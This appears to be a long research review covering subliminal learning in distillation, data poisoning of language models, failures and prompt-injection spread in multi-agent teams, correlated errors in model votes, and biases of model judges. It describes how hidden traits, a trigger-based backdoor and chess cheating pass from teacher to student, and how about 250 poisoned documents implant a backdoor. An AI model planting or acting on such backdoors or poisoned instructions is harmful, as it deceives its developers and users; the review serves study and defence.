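The experiments use distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often do this to get a cheaper model with similar abilities, but it is unclear what else the student picks up.

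### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. One prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, and the teacher answers 654, 823, 571 and so on. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the model behind the teacher and trains on the remaining prompts and answers, without the instruction about owls. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal, using many wordings of the question.

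Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, training the student on thousands of number lists written by the teacher. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on the output of a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control matters because training on number lists might change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's favourite.

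The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code and, according to the preprint, when it wrote out reasoning. In a more worrying experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning prone to harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but a student trained on the rest still produced harmful answers.

Traits transferred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. For instance, a GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its preference for owls to a Qwen student. If the numbers had contained an association with owls that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it too.

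### One small step from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why the starting model matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have then changed by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, express the core of the theorem in this form. Multiplying the student's change by the teacher's gives

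Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step cannot move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about.

A teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two parameters, a and b, both zero. The model's output on a number prompt is 2a + b, and b alone determines its preference for owls. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its output on the number prompt to 1. The student's output is still 0, so one gradient step toward the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the student's a by 0.2 and its b by 0.1. The student now has a slight preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. If the number output had been 2a, the change in the teacher's b would not have affected it, and the student's parameters would not have changed.

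Zhang and Chen tested how much of a hidden change in a teacher model passes to a student that sees only the teacher's ordinary outputs. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. A small, simple student network confused trousers with sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, picked up almost none of the confusion.

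The theorem guarantees only the first step, and only for a teacher that has stayed close to the starting point. It also doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, because an instruction gave that teacher its preference without changing its parameters, so Δ was zero.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this case. An instruction to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's lists then gives the student a similar vector. This explanation probably fits simple preferences better than skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best single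 steering vector the researchers found reached only 48.8%.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first training step. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three spare outputs that were not used in this training. They then trained a student network, which had the same starting parameters, to match only the spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

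78% of the student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network. The method would be hard to use as a defence, because a developer would have to know which trait to remove.

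### How much the starting model matters

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent directions the change can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

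Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. Once they tuned it separately for each rank, lower ranks transferred the preference more strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trainable. Training all the parameters can also transfer a preference, though it needs far more data, so the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA. But LoRA makes it much stronger, and many developers use LoRA because it needs less computing power.

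In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used models with 160 million parameters and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did, then measured the gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
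|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row is well above chance, so a shared starting point is not necessary. But most of the effect disappears without it, and some of the cross-model results came from training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Tests on larger models often find no transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from the Nemotron family on answers from their Qwen letter-counting teacher, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

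### A hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To test whether one could pass between models through unrelated data, Dubiński and colleagues trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained student models on the teachers' number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French on other prompts.

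The conditions favoured transfer. The researchers kept only the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher. At each position, the students also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the number it wrote. In a separate run, a student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The risk may therefore be greater for a laboratory that distils its own model, and so has those probabilities, than for a company that downloads a dataset and usually gets only the text.

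In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much these results matter in production, where datasets are larger and more varied.

### About 250 poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and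 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They wanted the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the results were similar.

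If about 250 documents are enough to poison both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter one, training on more text doesn't protect larger models. It also gives an attacker more places to plant the documents. If an attacker instead needed 0.1% of the training data, larger models would be safer, because poisoning would take about 155,000 documents of the study's average length for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 7,000 for the smallest.

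The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Its largest model was small by current standards, and a backdoor that triggers something more complicated than gibberish might need more poisoned examples. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

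An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's data cleaning. If one planted page in a hundred survives, the attacker must plant 25,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

### Whether poison reaches the next model

Developers may use a poisoned model to generate training data for another model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of what such models generate. Attackers usually can't choose the prompts that a developer uses to generate data, and if those prompts seldom touch on the subject of the poison, the model mostly writes normal text. The study concludes that models trained on this data are unlikely to be affected.

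That conclusion is weaker if the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. In a million generated texts, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 poisoned ones, four times the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the true rate may be far below 0.1% and a generated text may repeat only part of the poison. The low rate also applies only to ordinary poison, while the study mainly examines an attack designed to spread through synthetic data.

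Counting poisoned texts would also miss anything that passes subliminally. In the French experiment, the count would have been zero.

Having a model rewrite web pages before training removes some kinds of poison better than others. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison, including the kind meant to produce gibberish. But about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. This is to be expected, since a good rewrite should preserve a page's claims.

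### What content filters can catch

Filters work best on poison that looks out of place, such as gibberish, text in the wrong format and open references to a known trait. A believable false claim is harder to remove because the filter has to detect that it is false. The owl numbers contain nothing for a filter to recognise, and the student acquired the preference even though the filter worked as designed.

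A teacher model's traits can also pass to students through ordinary prose. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. A model judge that knew the preference removed answers in which it detected even subtle signs of it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some from other model families. Later work found traces in the remaining text that people and model judges could often identify, so a better filter might have stopped some of the transfer.

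A developer can also alter the data instead of filtering it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the hidden signal. However, Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only the frequency of each number, and their smallest models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. In a larger family of models, 5% to 36% remained. Paraphrasing also requires another model, which may have traits of its own.

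Because filters miss so much, the developer also has to test the student, and the wording of the test can change the result. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves with the model's standard opening instruction in its context window. When tested with that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Without it, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests. They recommend testing with both one-word questions and everyday requests. Neither kind of test will find a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

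### What to record about the source model

The provenance records that help a developer remove faulty synthetic data are also useful for security, but for that purpose they need more detail than a model's name. In the owl experiment, the biased teacher and its control could both have been listed as GPT-4.1, since they differed only in an instruction. The stored prompt should therefore include any standing instructions to the teacher, and the record should also list the teacher's base model and any fine-tuning. Traits pass most easily between models that share a base model, and two products with different names may share one. A developer who knows that the teacher and student share a base model can generate data with a model from another family, which should greatly reduce subliminal transfer but would not stop a planted claim that is visible in the text.

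Knowing what the teacher trained on also helps predict how much of a trait it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a love of bears at either the start or the end. Both groups of teachers developed about the same preference for bears, but those trained with the statement at the start passed on substantially less of it. Testing the teachers' own preferences would not have revealed this difference.

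Some detection methods depend on such records. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares how different datasets from one teacher change a student, so a developer has to know which datasets came from the same teacher. The method assumes that a hidden trait pushes the student in the same direction in every dataset, while the effects of the individual tasks cancel out. If no records exist, the method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) may help, because it identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's parameters without using the training data.

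Records of where data came from and which models trained on it are most useful after someone has found a problem. Deleting a faulty teacher model's output from a dataset does not fix models already trained on it. With complete records, the developer can find those models, and any later ones that learned from them, and decide which to retest or retrain. Records cannot show that data is clean, since an attacker who plants poisoned web pages will not disclose it.

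## Several models working in a chain or a team

One model can pick up another's mistakes by reading its output, even if it was never trained on that output. In a team of agents this can happen at every step, because each agent works from what the others have written. Developers accept the risk because a team can split up a large job, do several parts at once, and have one agent check another's work.

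### Four ways to arrange a team

In a fixed pipeline, the developer decides the steps in advance. To answer a customer's complaint, for example, one model extracts the order number and the problem, a second finds the relevant policy, and a third writes the reply. The developer can test each step separately. But if the first model copies the order number wrongly, the other two will produce a reply about the wrong order. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

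An orchestrator is a model that decides how to divide a task and hands the parts to subagents. To compare five competitors' prices, it might send one subagent to each company's website and combine their reports. Each subagent has its own context window, so together they can read far more than one model could. However, a subagent starts with only what the orchestrator tells it, and the orchestrator sees only the reports that come back.

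Independent agents can also vote. For example, three models might each decide whether an invoice is fraudulent without seeing the others' answers, and ordinary software then takes the majority verdict.

Finally, the agents can discuss a task as peers. Three models might each estimate the cost of a building job, read one another's reasoning and revise their figures. If two of them leave out the roof, the third can correct them. But the others' arguments can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as happened in another of the forecasts in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and no debate did better than its strongest member working alone.

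### What Anthropic's research agents gained and cost

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the orchestrator behind Claude's Research feature. The orchestrator plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and decides whether their findings are sufficient. Another agent then adds the citations.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so it could mean, for example, a rise from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

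The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-search benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens. A single agent can't always use that many, though, because its context window fills up.

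Early versions wasted much of this effort. The orchestrator sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave vague instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers improved the results by having the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task limits. They also added rules on team size, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding.

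### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures like these in seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Their dataset has 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did.

Expert annotators first read a smaller set of traces and listed the failures they saw, without starting from a fixed list. They then labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and sharpened the definitions. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After a language model reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels, it labelled the full dataset.

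The resulting list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team accepts a result without proper checks |

The shares are approximate, and an earlier version of the study gave different ones. They also overstate how much goes wrong between agents. The most common failure in the second category, at 13.2% of all failures, is that an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The category's other failures make up about 19% of the total. Single agents are also known to repeat finished steps.

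A team of models can miss errors even when some of them are assigned to check the work. The multi-agent framework ChatDev imitates a software company by having models take roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester in a fixed order. Its models wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks but still had bugs, because none of them had tested it against the rules of chess.

*MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of these traces, added 780 new ones, and looked for implicit failures, which produce no error. It found 383 of them in 165 runs of one framework, Magentic-One. A language model did the labelling here too. When two people audited 45 of the traces, they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but both people independently spotted only five of these. Counts like these are probably too low, whoever does the labelling. The agents in the study also ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so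 the figures are weak evidence of how often teams of current models fail.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of models do better even without using more tokens. They gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total budget of reasoning tokens, and compared 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

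The researchers tested a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, peers that talk to one another, and a hybrid in which subagents report to an orchestrator but can also talk among themselves. A final step joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed for three of the arrangements.

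| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams of agents that communicated as peers did best on web research (35%) and office work (66%). Across all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse.

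Financial analysis divides naturally among subagents. One can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft does not divide naturally. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took just a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

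Such waste mattered more because the team had the same token budget as a single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and an orchestrated team took 27.7, so a mean budget of 4,800 tokens allowed about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. This is a fair test of whether teamwork itself helps, but the conditions were harsher than those for Anthropic's system, which relied on using more tokens.

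Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents help little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, adjusted for having only six benchmarks. However, that p-value belongs to a different term in their statistical model, which shows only that scores are higher on tasks that a single agent does better on. The term for diminishing returns from extra agents has a p-value of 0.105 after the same adjustment. The results in the table fit the claim only loosely, since peers improved on a 63% baseline in office work, while an orchestrator lowered scores on command-line tasks with a 34% baseline. A developer would do better to ask whether the task divides into separate parts.

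### Error amplification of 17.2

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the traces to estimate error amplification, meaning how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with 1.0 for a single agent, amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrator. These figures are not ratios of failed tasks. Single agents already failed about half their tasks, so independent agents could not have failed 17 times as many. By the study's other measure, which compares the share of failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. When the researchers added amplification to their statistical model, it did not significantly predict performance on its own.

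The ranking is still plausible, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes that would get through if the agents' answers were simply joined together. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work. However, misread messages and conflicts over who should do what were more common in the hybrid, where agents communicated more, affecting 12.4% of cases compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone.

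### Newer models and larger teams

A 2026 revision of the study tested three newer models on 100 web research tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and 48% in its best team, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. Working in a team helped the other two more, raising Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Kim and colleagues had built a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It picked the hybrid for all three newer models, but another arrangement did better each time. Stronger models have come out since, so a developer should probably test a single agent and a team on the actual task rather than rely on a formula.

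In a team that mixes strong and weak models, the strong ones seem to be more useful as subagents than as orchestrators. In all three pairs that the researchers tested in both arrangements, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than the reverse, by two to five percentage points.

As teams grow, coordination eventually takes more work than the extra agents save. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, though total token use kept rising as teams grew. This doesn't show that teams of eight built the best applications.

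### When a vote helps

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the models always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

A correlation of 0 means that one model's error doesn't help predict whether another will err, and a correlation of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. Real models fall in between. In a simple model of correlated voters from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a correlation of 0.25 would reduce the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to about 84.3%, which removes more than half of the gain from voting. The study measured language models' trading signals, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. Independent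 voters of the same accuracy would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but these models did so 59.9% of the time, about the same as one voter.

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with public weights judge whether claims were true, and found that correlation between the errors in their answers. If two reviewers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both will accept the same false claim with probability

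p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two reviewers who each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, they would both accept 3.25%. The second reviewer is still well worth having, but more than three times as many false claims get through as a developer would expect if they assumed independence.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activations instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Each model's own error rate mattered more than whether the pair came from different families.

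Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes their agreement look convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case that better models will make voting safer, although better models also make fewer errors.

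In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one is right. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of them gave the same wrong option.

Adding voters helps only up to a limit when their votes are correlated. If n voters have correlation ρ, their vote shares vary about as much as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The same limit applies to repeated attempts by one model. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The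 paper also found that giving each attempt at a mathematics problem a different strategy didn't help.

A large vote can still give the wrong answer if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of questions are misleading, and each model is right 35% of the time on those and 85% of the time on the rest. Each model's overall accuracy is then 80%. A majority vote of three is right about 87% of the time, but even a very large vote can't exceed 90%, because the majority will be wrong on the misleading questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applied a statistical model of this kind to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and found that shared errors keep the error rate above a minimum however large the committee is. It also used the statistical model to choose how many votes to require when one kind of mistake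 is worse than another. For instance, a company might require a unanimous vote before paying an invoice, and accept that this will delay some genuine ones.

A developer can run the proposed voters on past cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. If they often do, replacing one of them with a different source of evidence, such as a lookup in the company's order records, will probably help more than adding another model.

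### How a compromise spreads between agents

A message from one agent is untrusted input to the next, even if the same company runs both, because the sender may have read hostile text. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' job-applicant test, a planted instruction had no effect on the first two agents but worked on a third because the orchestrator's request contained it. Separating instructions from data in messages between agents stopped all the fixed attacks in their tests.

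How far a compromise can spread depends on how the models are arranged. In a pipeline, it affects the later steps. In a team with an orchestrator, it can spread from one subagent to the orchestrator, which instructs all the others. When three agents vote, one compromised agent can't overturn a verdict the other two agree on, but a poisoned web page that all three read may sway them all.

A malicious message has the most routes to spread when agents communicate as peers. If each compromised agent writes to m others, and each recipient follows the message with probability q, then each compromised agent compromises mq others on average. The number of compromised agents grows at first if mq is greater than 1. In a group of ten agents that all write to one another, m is nine, so the message spreads if it works on slightly more than one recipient in nine.

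An attack can also look like an ordinary fault. *LumiMAS* (2025) matches injected instructions and poisoned memory to the kinds of failure on Cemri and colleagues' list, such as drifting from the task or ignoring another agent's input. An operator can't tell from the symptom whether an attacker caused it, and so needs logs that show which agent wrote each message and what outside material that agent had read by then.

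Agents can pass on bad behaviour without any attacker. AISI's test agents did so through the accounts and files they left behind, so shared storage and credentials need the same caution as messages. Giving each agent only the permissions it needs (least privilege) also limits the damage. If the agent that reads outside email can't send any, and the agent that sends email can write only to approved addresses, an instruction that spreads through the whole team still can't get the data out by email.

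### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

In the largest published team effort, a program could check the answer, which avoided the main weakness of votes and model reviewers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working in parallel settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

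The proof took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output. If the 10,000 agents produced all of those tokens, they averaged around 13 million each, compared with 4,800 for a whole team attempting a task in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

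People directed some of the work. The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful insights and passed these on. Keeping the groups apart at first made it less likely that they would all share one mistaken idea. Quanta Magazine reports that the winning approach relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

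Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The result of this check doesn't depend on how many agents accept the proof or how well they argue for it. People still had to confirm that the statement proved in Lean was the one mathematicians had asked about.

With a reliable proof checker, a team needs only one correct attempt. Suppose each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of finding a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The checker would identify a correct proof, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly reject it.

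OpenAI did not report giving the same model and budget to a single agent or a small team, so the result doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. Most work that companies give to agents also has no equivalent of Lean. Tests can check some of a program's behavior, but no software can certify that a market report includes everything important.

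Lean also checks only the finished proof, not what the agents did to find it. OpenAI gave the agents a stored copy of the internet to read and says it kept them isolated and monitored throughout.

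## Models that grade and attack other models

OpenAI could trust its fluid-flow proof because a program checked every step. No such program can decide whether a summary is clear or medical advice is complete. Paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do the grading. They also train models to attack other models, because a model can try far more attacks than a person. In both cases, grading mistakes can mislead the developer and spread to any model trained on the grades.

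### How a model judge scores an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences better, but comparing 10 models takes 45 pairings per question, and comparing 100 takes 4,950.

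Rubric scoring splits a grade into weighted yes-or-no criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for the right dose of medicine, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that gives the right dose and doesn't mention antibiotics, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor, gets 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7.

Benchmarks average such scores to rank models. Developers also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly marks the fever answer as including advice to see a doctor, the score rises to 1.0, and training makes the model more likely to leave that advice out again.

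### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. They collected answers from six models and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these rates fell to 66% and 63%.

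Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue that such percentages overstate how good judges are because some agreement happens by chance. In their test of 21 judges, 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. But chance explains only part of that drop. If two raters choose between two equally likely winners, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues' figures give a kappa of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.45 between two people. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was only moderate in both cases.

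The 2023 judges also had clear biases. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. When the researchers lengthened 23 answers without adding information, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

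### Order, length and tone in current judges

The strongest judge models have almost stopped favoring answers because of their position in the prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones. For the 2026 models, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than sending the same prompt twice did. For the older two, it changed 37 and 21 more.

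Findings on whether judges favour longer answers depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they compared ordinary answers, in which extra length may add something useful. Two 2026 studies instead added filler to one answer. In *Judging the Judges*, three models favoured the longer version and Claude favoured the shorter one. All five judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues penalised padding, and each rejected some answers it had preferred without the padding.

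An emotional tone or an invented citation also changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. The judges tended to penalise the citations, which may be sensible, since all were fake and some were implausible. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. For a typical cheaper judge, adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. A benchmark that added citations only to worse answers would make this bias look like good judgement.

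That cheaper kind, called a typed decision model, returns a probability for each option without writing any text, and costs about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model judge. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B. Adding a claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed an extra 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 for these two, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Converting a model into a cheaper judge can therefore add a bias, even if its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changes.

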